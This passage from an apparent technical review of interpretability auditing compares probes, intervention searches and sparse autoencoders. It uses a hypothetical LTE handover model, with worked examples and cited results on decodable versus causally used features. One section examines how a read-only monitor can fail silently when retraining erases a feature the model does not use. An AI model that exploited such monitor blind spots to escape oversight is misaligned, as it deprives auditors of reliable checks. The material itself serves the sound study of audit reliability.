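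Removing every neuron one at a time, across the three models, identified 596 neurons whose removal spoils correct answers. MechaRule found 456 of them, including all 89 that changed at least half of the answers, with 2 to 4% as many removals. It did much worse at finding neurons whose removal turns wrong answers into right ones, identifying only 24 of 207. An auditor could therefore use it to find the neurons that support correct decisions, but not those behind a model's mistakes.

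The results also show why gradient estimates need checking. In Qwen2-7B, 42 of the 50 neurons with the largest effects when MechaRule removed them were in layers 3 and 4, but none of the 50 neurons with the highest gradient scores were. A search that ran real removals only on those 50 top-scoring neurons would have missed all 42.

By default, MechaRule removes neurons only while the model writes its answer, after it has read the prompt. For event A3, this could miss the neurons that compare the two cells if the model finishes the comparison while reading. On a separate test of sentence reasoning, Sovrano and colleagues found no reliable neurons with the default setting and had to intervene during reading as well.

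### What each search costs

| Search | Labels | Computation | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary first | none to learn the dictionary, then labelled scenarios to match it | heavy training once per layer, then little per concept | read activations |
| Probe | labelled scenarios for every concept | one run per scenario and a quick fit | read activations |
| Intervention | matched pairs, and for causal abstraction the answer expected after each swap | one run per swap, or three passes per pair with gradient estimates; DAS also trains a rotation for each place it searches | read and overwrite activations; gradients for estimates and DAS |

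For a numerical rule, the labels for an intervention take little more work to produce than those for a probe, because a program can generate the pairs and compute the expected answers. Labels are harder to produce for a clinical guideline, because somebody has to write pairs of cases that differ only in the relevant condition, and graders have to agree on both cases.

The extra access needed to search by intervention is a smaller drawback than it appears from the table, because the verification step also requires overwriting activations. An outside auditor who can only read activations could train a dictionary or a probe but could not verify the result. Any auditor able to complete the audit could therefore also search by swapping activations, although DAS and the gradient estimates also need gradients.

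## Whether a readable feature is one the model uses

Suppose a probe predicts the A3 condition almost perfectly on fresh scenarios. How much should this raise an auditor's confidence that the model's handover decisions depend on what the probe reads? By Bayes' rule, that depends on how often a condition is just as readable when the model does not use it:

odds of use after the result = odds before × P(readable if used) / P(readable if unused)

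Suppose an auditor starts with a 50% probability that the model uses a particular condition, and 95% of the conditions the model uses are readable. If only 10% of unused conditions are readable, finding that this one is readable raises the probability to 90%. If 80% of unused conditions are readable, the same finding raises it to only 54%.

### How often unused conditions are readable

Many conditions that a model doesn't use are likely to be readable from its activations. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) distinguish between variables that a simple function can compute from the activations and variables that also determine some aspect of the output. In their example, an activation has two parts, with the variable in one part and the later layers using only the other. They add that when activations have many dimensions, some linear probe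 will probably pick out some simple fact about the world, whether or not the later layers use it.

An untrained network, like the baseline in the board-game work, has learned no rule, so probing one shows how readable a condition can be when the network doesn't use it. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, gave engineering sketches written out as text to eight pretrained language models and to randomly initialised copies, and trained probes on both. One task was to tell whether a sketch has too few geometric constraints, too many or the right number. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.72 to 0.74 on the pretrained models and 0.68 to 0.69 on the random ones, compared with about 0.33 for guessing. Because the random models scored nearly as well, a high probe score on this task is almost no evidence that a model uses the condition.

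Training made more difference for relations between two elements of a sketch, such as "parallel" or "tangent". Probes scored 0.68 to 0.72 on the pretrained models and 0.48 to 0.55 on the random ones. But when Liang and colleagues prompted the pretrained models to name the relation, their answers scored only 0.03 to 0.34. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for each model's preference for certain labels raised the scores to between 0.14 and 0.38, still far below the probes.

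Fine-tuning three of the models on 400 labelled pairs raised their scores from 0.09–0.14 to 0.64–0.70. The information was therefore present or easy to learn, although the original answers hardly reflected it. Fine-tuning can change a model's activations as well as how it turns them into answers, so this result does not show that the original models already represented the information and only failed to express it.

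### Why a probe can pick a direction the model ignores

A probe can also go wrong when the model does use the condition. Emneby and colleagues explain how this happens in linear regression, where the target is a number such as the neighbour's lead. They describe the activations by their principal components, which are perpendicular directions whose readings are uncorrelated across the dataset. After subtracting the averages, the fit splits into a separate problem for each direction. If *z*ⱼ is the reading of scenario *j* along one direction and *f*ⱼ is the target, ridge regression picks the weight *w* that minimises

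Σ (*w* *z*ⱼ − *f*ⱼ)² + *λ* *w*²

At the minimum the derivative is zero, so

Σ *z*ⱼ(*w* *z*ⱼ − *f*ⱼ) + *λ* *w* = 0

Solving for *w* and dividing top and bottom by the number of scenarios, *n*, gives

*w* = cov / (variance + *λ*/*n*)

Here cov is the covariance of the reading with the target, and variance is the variance of the reading.

With *λ* = 0, the weight is the covariance divided by the variance, so a small accidental covariance can produce a large weight along a direction where activations hardly vary. In a random sample of size *n*, a direction unrelated to the target typically has a covariance of about *σ*ᵥ*σ*_f / √*n*, where *σ*ᵥ and *σ*_f are the standard deviations of the reading and the target. Its weight is then about *σ*_f / (*σ*ᵥ√*n*), which grows without limit as *σ*ᵥ approaches zero.

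In this invented example, there are 10,000 scenarios and the target has a standard deviation of 1. The model uses one direction, which has a standard deviation of 2, and ignores another, which has a standard deviation of 0.001.

| Direction | Variance | Covariance with target | Weight, *λ* = 0 | Weight, *λ* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.249 |
| Quiet and unused | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.001 |

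Without regularisation, the unused direction gets 40 times the weight of the used one (10 compared with 0.25). This is hard to see in the predictions, because each weight multiplies a reading and the unused direction's readings are tiny. The unused direction typically contributes only 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 to a prediction, while the used one contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

A swap along the probe's direction does reveal it. Scaled to length 1, the unregularised probe is about (0.025, 0.9997), almost perpendicular to the used direction. Suppose two scenarios differ by 4 along the used direction and by 0.001 along the quiet one. Their probe readings differ by about 0.1, so the swap moves the activation by about 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025 along the used direction, rather than 4, and the model's answer will barely change. With *λ* = 100, the swap moves the activation by almost the full 4.

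### The two experiments behind the derivation

Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks. The first was a small transformer that predicts the output of a random process with three hidden states. To predict well, it has to track the probability of each state, and those three probabilities were the probe's target. The second was Llama-2-7B, and the probe's target there was a person's birth year, scaled to a variance of 1.

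For Llama, they took the value along a direction from the run for one person, put it into the run for another, and compared the decade the model then predicted with the first person's real decade. For the small transformer, they pushed the activation towards new state probabilities and compared the output with the correct output for those probabilities. The intervention loss is the average squared error in each comparison. They also trained a direction with DAS, which learns from the effects of swaps rather than from labels.

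| Network | Direction | Prediction loss | Intervention loss | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | no regularisation | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | ridge, *λ* = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | no regularisation | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | ridge, *λ* = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
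| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

In both networks, the probe that predicted best had almost no effect. Its intervention loss on Llama was 13.7, the same as if the activation had been left unchanged. The DAS direction had the most effect on Llama's answers but explains only 31% of the variation in birth years. An auditor who ranked these three directions by how well they fit the labels would get the reverse of their order by effect.

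Scoring the probes on people they had not been trained on would have corrected part of that ranking. When the researchers held back a fifth of the Llama data, the unregularised probe's loss rose from 0.05 on its training data to 0.38 on the held-out data, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. On the small transformer, however, the unregularised probe was still inert even though it predicted held-out sequences about ten times better than the ridge probe.

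That second result may be less relevant to ordinary audits than it seems. One direction held 91.5% of the unregularised probe's squared weight, but the variance along it was only about 10⁻¹⁸. Variation that small could be little more than rounding error, and an auditor could discard such directions before fitting a probe. The Llama result does not depend on such an extreme case, because the probe there spread its weight over thousands of components. DAS found no effective direction among combinations of the 100 components with the most weight.

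As *λ* grows, the weights in ridge regression become proportional to each direction's covariance with the target, so a direction that varies a lot but is unrelated to birth year still gets almost no weight. The best ridge direction in Llama had a variance of 3.83 and put little weight on the top principal component, whose variance was 25,570.

Emneby and colleagues chose *λ* by intervention loss rather than by how well it predicts, and they recommend that others do the same. They used the labels to compute about a dozen candidate directions, and used interventions only to choose among them. The chosen direction still left a large error. The typical error fell from 3.7 decades with no effective intervention to 2.7 with the ridge probe and 2.5 with DAS. The researchers studied one large model and numerical targets, so their derivation is suggestive but does not strictly apply to yes-or-no conditions,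 for which auditors usually fit logistic regression.

### Failed attempts to steer

Other studies test readable directions by steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activation instead of copying a value from another run. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) followed six sizes of the Pythia language model, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, through eight points in training on four families of short tasks. From the first point, step 1,000, probes read the target variable with an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every size. The models' own answers improved much later. In the largest model, their AUROC rose from 0.52 at step 1,000 to 0.91 at the end of training.

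Xun then added each probe's direction to the model's activations at the layer where the probe was fitted, and compared the change in the answer with the change caused by random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training step, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random ones. In four, all in the first 2,000 steps, adding the direction pushed the answer the wrong way. It helped in one, the largest model at step 8,000. About two of 48 results would fall outside that range by chance, one of them positive, so the single success is weak evidence.

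These conditions make an effect hard to find. Of the 48 combinations, 42 use unfinished models, many of which could barely do the tasks, and a model that cannot yet give the right answer may not use the variable. All six finished models also gave null results, but in the two largest, the noise level was about twice the largest effect the study measured anywhere. A repeat on two sizes of another model, OLMo-2, gave results in the same direction, which Xun rates as weak support.

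The test also used only one kind of edit, at one place. Li and colleagues point out that a transformer may read and write the same variable at several layers, so an effective intervention may have to edit several layers. Xun defends the simple edit as the most direct test. If pushing along the direction a probe reads does nothing, anyone who claims control has to explain why a more elaborate edit would work. One explanation is that the probe's direction can be nearly perpendicular to the one the model uses.

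Liang and colleagues had no more success steering their sketch models with the difference of means. Steering from "no constraint" towards "parallel" produced the intended answer at most 7.0% of the time, compared with up to 8.2% for random directions. The three models they steered had scored 0.09 to 0.14 on the task, about the level of guessing. A failure to steer the LTE model on handovers would be more informative, because that model nearly always gets them right, so something inside it must be producing the right answers.

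In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025), Haque, Turnbull and colleagues studied p-IgGen, a small language model that generates antibody sequences one amino acid at a time. They trained TopK autoencoders on its activations and looked for features that signal IGHJ4, one of the genes that can supply the end of an antibody's heavy chain. The best feature in the last layer had an F1 of 0.75, compared with about 0.51 for a feature that is always on. A feature in an earlier layer reached 0.95. But adding the last layer's top features to the activations did not reliably raise the share of IGHJ4 sequences, and attempts with other genes and layers also failed.

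The features' activity suggests why. Each of the top three fired mainly at a single position near the end of the chain. Two of these positions hold amino acids that all human genes of this type share, and the third holds one found only in IGHJ4. A feature that recognises an amino acid the model has already written is a good sign of the gene, but it may fire too late to influence which gene the model writes. The LTE counterpart would be a feature that responds to the digits of a signal value.

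Haque and colleagues then tried an ordered autoencoder, whose training pushes general features to the front of the dictionary. One of its early features was active across much of the sequence, and the share of IGHJ4 rose steadily as they added more of that feature (correlation 0.94). The model therefore had a direction that controlled the gene, but matching TopK features to labels had not found it.

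### When a better-fitted direction works

One defense of searching by labels is that a direction with no effect may be a bad estimate of one that the model uses. The ordered autoencoder and the ridge probe both support this defense. In the worked example, the two probes make almost identical predictions, yet their directions are nearly perpendicular. An auditor who finds that a probe's direction has no effect therefore doesn't yet know whether the model uses the condition.

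Sadeghi and Becker measured how much the choice of direction matters when side effects on unrelated text are held constant. The direction that best read the truth of answers had only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For the sentiment of reviews, the two directions were about equally effective. Refitting may therefore make a large difference for one concept and none for another.

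*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) offers a more general explanation. It estimates how strongly the outputs of four language models respond to a small push in any direction, and finds that the response is concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand. Ordinary probes for 50 concepts pointed only partly into this sensitive region. Confining the probes to the 128 most influential directions raised the typical steering score by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, and lowered detection accuracy only from 93.8 to 90.4%.

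The effect of a direction also varied between texts, and in some texts pushing along it suppressed the concept. Whether the model uses a direction therefore depends on the text. An auditor should test this on the prompts where the model makes the decision, since a feature that matters for a handover may do nothing when the model only reports a signal value.

Judging a probe's parts by their weights is risky for the same reason. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a true-or-false probe down into autoencoder features and removes some of them. Removing features chosen partly by their activity changed the model's answers 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as removing the features that lined up best with the probe's weights. In the worked example, the quiet direction also has the larger weight but the smaller contribution.

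A probe's reading can also be too weak to be worth testing. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports removing probe directions for the tendency to give in from three models. Removing the directions whose probes scored 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, although the first score was clearly better than chance. Removing the one whose probe scored 0.778 reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a threshold.

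### Whether a monitor needs only to read

Xun concludes from the Pythia results that a probe can be excellent for detecting a feature even if it is useless for changing the model's behavior. On this view, an operator who only wants to monitor a model can ignore whether the model uses the features the probe detects.

A readable feature can be useful even if the model doesn't use it. For example, a hospital model might read a patient's record and propose a dose. A probe that detects "the patient is pregnant" could alert a doctor even if the proposed dose ignores the pregnancy. Because the alert is about the patient, the hospital can check its accuracy against the records.

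An audit is meant to establish why the model made a decision, and reading a feature is not enough to do that. Suppose Model B, which hands over whenever the serving signal is below −110 dBm, also computes a comparison of the two cells that matches the rule perfectly but has no effect on its decisions. If the serving cell is at −115 dBm, the neighbour is at −105 dBm and the margin is 3 dB, the rule's condition holds, the comparison feature is active and the phone changes cells. The live check that Jiang and colleagues propose would classify this decision as normal. But the model handed over because −115 is below −110, and it would have done the same with no stronger neighbour in range.

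The check would catch Model B when the serving cell is at −85 and the neighbour is at −78, because the feature is active but the phone stays on the serving cell. A program that compares each decision with the detector's label would also catch it, without looking inside the model. An idle feature that matches the rule perfectly gives the same information as the detector, so monitoring it adds nothing for a numerical rule, where the detector can run on live measurements.

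It also adds the risk that retraining will erase a feature the model doesn't use. No decision would change, so the monitor would start to fail while every output test still passed. Erasing a feature that decisions depend on is much more likely to change the outputs.

### Conditions the model uses but a probe misses

An auditor can make the opposite mistake and record "none found" for a condition that decisions depend on. For example, the condition may be that signal power is between −100 and −90 dBm, in a network where one layer stores signal strength along a single direction. If the scenarios are spread evenly from −110 to −80 dBm, a signal inside the band is stronger than half of those outside it and weaker than the other half, so the reading along that direction has an AUROC of 0.5 for the band, the same as chance. The next MLP can still pick out the band with two thresholds, and the decision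 can depend on the result. A regression on signal strength would find the direction that a test using the yes-or-no label misses.

Something similar can happen when information is moving from one part of a network to another. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count objects. They copied the middle-layer activation at one object's position in a picture of two objects to the same object's position in a picture of only that object. The model's answer changed from 1 to 2, although probes read the count poorly at such positions. In the last layers, probes read the count there with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activation no longer changed the answer.

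With three or four objects, swaps in the middle layers moved the answer towards the right count but often fell short of it. The activations there seem to hold a rough version of the count, so this seems to be weak readability rather than a hidden variable.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers 72 combinations of model and task. In ten of them, steering worked but two linear decoders could not recover the relevant information. A small nonlinear network recovered it in five of those ten. Both linear decoders were versions of the logit lens, which applies the model's own output weights to an activation, so a probe trained on labels might have done better.

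Memorisation is a problem again with more powerful probes. On a task about the colours of objects, the nonlinear probe ranked the right answer in its top ten 82 to 88% of the time. It did so 88 to 99% of the time on a control task with meaningless labels, so the colour score alone is not good evidence that the model encodes colour.

A direction can have a large effect under intervention and still predict a label less accurately than a random direction. In Qwen3-VL-8B, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) identifies a direction with a far larger effect under intervention than any of 100 random directions. Yet that direction predicted which of two tasks the prompt contained with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. The direction may carry something other than which task is present, but an auditor looking for directions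 that predict the task would have missed it.

Probes trained on the decision can also miss features that cause it. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) describes this problem for brain recordings. If one feature affects the response only through another, the first adds nothing to a prediction that already includes the second. In an LTE model, for example, the neighbour's lead might determine the outcome of the A3 comparison, which then determines the handover. A probe that predicts handovers from all the features would give weight to the outcome and none to the lead, though both are causes.

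### Settling the question for one audit

For a given model and condition, an auditor can use matched pairs to determine whether the model uses a readable feature. The model must get both cases in each pair right, for example neighbours at −91 and −93 dBm.

1. Swap the whole activation at the layer and position where the feature was found. If the decision does not change, this site cannot show whether the model uses the feature, and the auditor needs to try other sites or several at once.
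2. Swap only the reading along the feature's direction, and express the effect as a share of the effect of the whole swap.
3. Do the same with random directions, scaled to change the activation by the same amount.
4. If the feature has little effect, refit it with stronger regularisation or train a direction with DAS, and test the new direction on pairs, templates and offsets that played no part in the fitting.

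Suppose swapping the whole activation at a site moves the decision score by 4 points, swapping only the feature's direction moves it by 3.2, and swapping random directions moves it by 0.1. The feature then carries most of what the site contributes to the decision. If swapping the feature's direction moves the score by only 0.1 but swapping a refitted direction moves it by 3, the model uses the condition, but the original probe located it poorly. If no single direction has much effect but the whole swap does, the condition may occupy several dimensions or have no linear form, and the record should list it as unresolved instead of unused.

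A null result should be reported with the largest effect it doesn't rule out. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a model in which a linear probe recovered a truth label perfectly. Steering along the probe's direction at four small strengths produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials each. With 95% confidence, the true rate at each strength is therefore below 0.3%. With only 50 trials, that bound would have been almost 6%. The strongest steering was only 8.6% of the activation's typical length, so the bound doesn't apply to larger strengths. Swapping values between real scenarios avoids having to guess a strength, because the size of the change comes from values the model itself produces.

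## Whether the units found belong to the model or to the tool

Suppose an auditor trains a dictionary on the LTE model's activations and finds aligned features for all the concepts that handovers depend on. A colleague trains a second dictionary on the same activations, changing only the random starting values, and finds no aligned feature for one of those concepts. Jiang and colleagues grant a certificate only if every concept relevant to the model's decisions has an aligned feature, so the same model would pass with the first dictionary and fail with the second.

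An auditor can accept some arbitrariness in the units. Two dictionaries may divide up the activations differently and still give the same result, for each handover, on whether the model represented the A3 condition. If their results differ, the certificate is in doubt because it depends on the auditor's choice of tool.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* cites a 2025 report by Paulo and Belrose that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. The paper also examines one autoencoder a tenth of the way through training. It already explained 82% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% at the end, but many of its directions still had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with their random starting values. If directions move that little, the features an auditor finds will depend partly on those starting values.

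### A test with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* therefore uses artificial activations in 100 dimensions, each a sum of about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200. The researchers trained four types of autoencoder on these activations, each with 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active at a time, so a perfect dictionary was possible.

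When all the features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them and the other three types recovered almost none. One of the three, BatchTopK, found three features out of 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other types recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The features' frequencies ranged from about six in 100 inputs to three in a million, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If recovery had followed frequency exactly, TopK would have found the features that occur at least once in about 1,100 inputs and missed the rest. An auditor will therefore probably find a common concept, such as a band of signal power,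 more easily than a condition that arises in one handover in 10,000, so failing to find a rare concept is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

### Frozen baselines

For real activations, the researchers asked how well an autoencoder does when it cannot properly learn its features. They built three baselines:

- The frozen decoder keeps random output directions throughout training.
- The frozen encoder keeps random values for the directions that determine when each entry fires.
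- The soft-frozen decoder lets the output directions move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

Training adjusted everything else as usual. The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 entries, trained on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B. The probing test predicts a concept from the single best entry, and guessing scores 0.5. The editing test copies entries from one subject to another. For example, it tries to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. Its score is the average of how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves the others.

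| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Single-entry probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen entries were also nearly as easy to describe in words as those of the fully trained autoencoder. Given a description of an entry, a language model predicted which texts would activate it with an accuracy of 0.88 for the soft-frozen entries and 0.90 for the fully trained ones.

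The paper concludes that its baselines match trained autoencoders, but only by using the best baseline for each test. The frozen decoder scored 0.55 on editing, close to the roughly 0.5 that an edit with no effect would score for preserving every other fact. The soft-frozen decoder did match the trained one on editing, but its directions are only partly random. Each can turn until its cosine with any chosen feature is 0.6, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A stricter version limits that cosine to about 0.3, and it still scored 0.68 on editing and 0.64 on probing. At the other two sites tested, all the editing scores, trained or frozen, lie between 0.48 and 0.53, so editing scores there hardly help distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one.

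The probing result matters most for the LTE audit, because Jiang and colleagues matched single dictionary entries to a concept. Training the dictionary helped, but a dictionary of random directions achieved more than four-fifths of the trained dictionary's improvement over guessing.

The LTE dictionary was a TopK autoencoder, the type that did best on the artificial data. This is only mildly reassuring, because frozen TopK autoencoders also stayed competitive with the trained one on Gemma's real activations, and the researchers who ran these tests attribute TopK's earlier success to the simplicity of the artificial data. They attribute part of the probing result to chance matches among 73,728 entries, which is less of a concern for the LTE dictionary because it had only about 300 in use. Its features may well be good, but nobody can infer this from how well they match the concepts or how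 easily people can describe them.

### Matches that never fire

An auditor who already has a direction for a concept, perhaps from a probe, might look for the dictionary entry whose output direction is closest to it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested such matches in a tiny network that compresses 32 features into eight dimensions. The network represented 22 of them well and dropped the rest. Bal trained TopK autoencoders with 128 entries on the network's activations, matched each of the 22 features to the entry with the highest absolute cosine similarity, and checked whether the entry fired when only that feature was present.

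Two of the 22 matched entries never fired in a good autoencoder with four entries active at a time, compared with 17 in a deliberately poor one with 13 active. Removing an entry that never fires has no effect. Bal writes in the abstract that the 17 met the usual threshold for a match, a cosine of 0.90, but only one of them did.

Bal then repeated the experiment with settings that make training exactly repeatable. The good autoencoder again had two inert matches out of 22. The poor one now matched 18 features above the threshold, three of them inert. Earlier autoencoders with the same number of active entries had matched only about two of the 22 features on average across three seeds. Bal stresses that the qualitative finding survived, but a change from about two matches to 18 is a serious instability for an auditor.

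The two inert matches in the good autoencoder had cosines above 0.999. They came from pairs of features that the network stores in opposite directions, which does little harm if the two rarely occur together. For example, the two-slot model might represent "the neighbour is stronger by the margin" as (0.6, 0.8) and "the serving cell is stronger by the margin" as (−0.6, −0.8), while the dictionary has one entry for both, with direction (0.6, 0.8).

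- When the neighbour is stronger, at strength 2, the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The entry scores 0.72 + 1.28 = 2, so it fires.
- When the serving cell is stronger, the activation is (−1.2, −1.6) and the score is −2. Bal's autoencoders set negative scores to zero, so the entry stays off.

The entry lies exactly along the line of the second concept, but removing it in the second case does nothing. An auditor can still steer with it, because forcing it to −2 writes the second concept, (−1.2, −1.6), into the activation. In Bal's good autoencoder, forcing the two inert entries to a negative value moved the intended output 203 and 310 times as much as it moved the average other output.

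Jiang and colleagues match features by their activity, so an entry that never fires cannot get onto their list. The same geometry would instead produce a false "none found" for the second concept. Their library contains a pair of opposites, "A3 triggered" and "A3 not triggered", and their search found features for both. If the search fails for one member of such a pair, the auditor can check the scores of the other member's entry before the autoencoder discards the negative ones.

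Bal also compared 83 concepts with a published dictionary for GPT-2 small. Seven matched with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those seven never fired. With so few matches, the true share that never fire could be anywhere from under 1% to 58%. A more useful warning is that a single entry was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Every direction has a nearest entry, so finding one does not show that the dictionary contains the concept.

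### Features that drop out when the wording changes

A feature can also fire during the search but not in operation. Suppose *K* is 32 and the A3 entry has the 32nd highest score, 1.02, just ahead of another entry at 1.00. If a different prompt template raises the other entry to 1.05, the A3 entry drops out even though its score is still 1.02. The live check would then label a correct handover as a shortcut.

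In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it stays active when someone rewrites the text without changing its meaning. They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of *K*, then averaged the sensitivity of rare features (those active on 0.5 to 5% of inputs).

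| What varied | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K*: 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary size: 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising *K* improved reconstruction but made rare features less reliable, so an auditor who chooses *K* by reconstruction error will tend to set it too high. Dictionary size made little difference. Common features stayed active on more than 95% of rewritten texts in the settings the researchers compared.

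An active feature's margin is its score minus the score it needs to stay in the top *K*. Of the features with the smallest margins, 94% dropped out after rewriting, compared with 0.6% of those with the largest. One feature, ranked last of the 128 active features with a margin of 0.022, fell to 155th. An auditor can therefore use the margins to see which features are at risk of dropping out.

Huang and colleagues also tried to fix this by penalising the autoencoder during training whenever a feature active on the original text did not score clearly above its closest competing features on the rewritten text. On new texts, the penalty raised the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555. It helped slightly in Qwen2.5-1.5B and not at all in Gemma-2-9B.

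This may affect the LTE dictionary less than the GPT-2 ones. It used the smallest of these values of *K*, 32, and its features were active at about one position in nine on average, so they were more common than the rare group. Rare features in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a relative of the LTE model, stayed active on 93 to 99% of rewritten texts. But the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in a text before encoding them, so these figures may not apply to a monitor that reads one token at a time.

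### Splitting, absorption and dictionary size

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad entry with several narrower ones, such as one for A3 with weak signals and one for A3 with strong signals. The grouping procedure of Klotz and colleagues can handle such splits.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has a general entry for "the A3 condition holds" and a specific one for "the A3 condition holds and the phone is moving fast". The specific entry's output direction already includes the A3 part, so when a fast phone meets the condition, that entry can reconstruct the activation by itself. Leaving the general entry off frees a place for another entry. The general entry then fires only for slow phones that meet the condition.

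If fast phones make up 10% of the cases in which A3 holds, and the general entry makes no other errors, its F1 is 0.95. An auditor would probably accept the entry and stop looking. The live check would then label every A3 handover of a fast phone a shortcut. Bal reports that Chanin and colleagues found absorption in the autoencoders of real language models, and that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

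In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any dictionary size gives the right list of units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

To test completeness, researchers moved entries from larger dictionaries for GPT-2 into smaller ones. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. Adding such entries to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, so it had lacked some information entirely.

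One test of whether entries are atomic used a second autoencoder, trained on the output directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few other things. Given only descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so many entries may contain something their parts do not.

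Larger dictionaries combine concepts because doing so makes activations sparser. Suppose a model represents five bands of signal power and three deployment scenarios, one of which is "urban". A small dictionary can cover them with eight entries, two of which fire for each input. A larger one can have an entry for each of the 15 combinations, so that only one fires for each input. The larger dictionary then has no single entry for "urban", only five entries that each combine it with a different power band.

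Leask and colleagues advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. For an audit, that could mean trying several sizes and keeping the dictionary whose features best match the detectors' labels. The auditor then has to score that dictionary on fresh scenarios, because trying several makes a chance match more likely.

### The case for neurons

Researchers could avoid all these choices by studying units the model already has, so that two auditors of the same model would always start from the same units. The obvious candidates are the neurons in the hidden layer of each MLP. Unlike the coordinates of the residual stream, neurons are natural units to study because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Each neuron then adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation.

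The usual argument against using neurons as the units of analysis is superposition. A network with more concepts than neurons could distribute the concepts among its neurons in many almost equally good ways, so the concepts that end up on one neuron may be unrelated. On this view, researchers have to separate the concepts with a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, before they can study them.

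Cammarata rejects this argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata had helped find the circuit that introduced the idea, in which the image model InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature over several dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. According to the essay, no later neuron reads that combination. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were interpretable, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary design improvements that kept the size and training data the same. Smaller versions of the improved model had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general instead of several for particular kinds, but did not mix unrelated concepts.

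Cammarata also gives preliminary estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B, counting a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations separately. About 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Many jobs that seem unrelated have a common history. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy".

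Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one calls a single job. An auditor has to be strict about the second choice. A neuron that responds to both "neighbour stronger" and the A3 condition might count as having one job in the essay, but an audit has to separate the two.

Even if every neuron represented a single feature, the residual stream could still be in superposition. A language model has far more MLP neurons across its layers than dimensions in its residual stream, so the vectors that the neurons add must overlap. Reading the neurons directly would avoid that interference, but would show only what the MLPs compute. If attention heads carry out part of the comparison between two cells, there may be no neuron that corresponds to that part.

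*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert MLPs at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so most of the MLPs' contribution comes from a few strong activations. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and a language model given a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, when the alternatives were random text.

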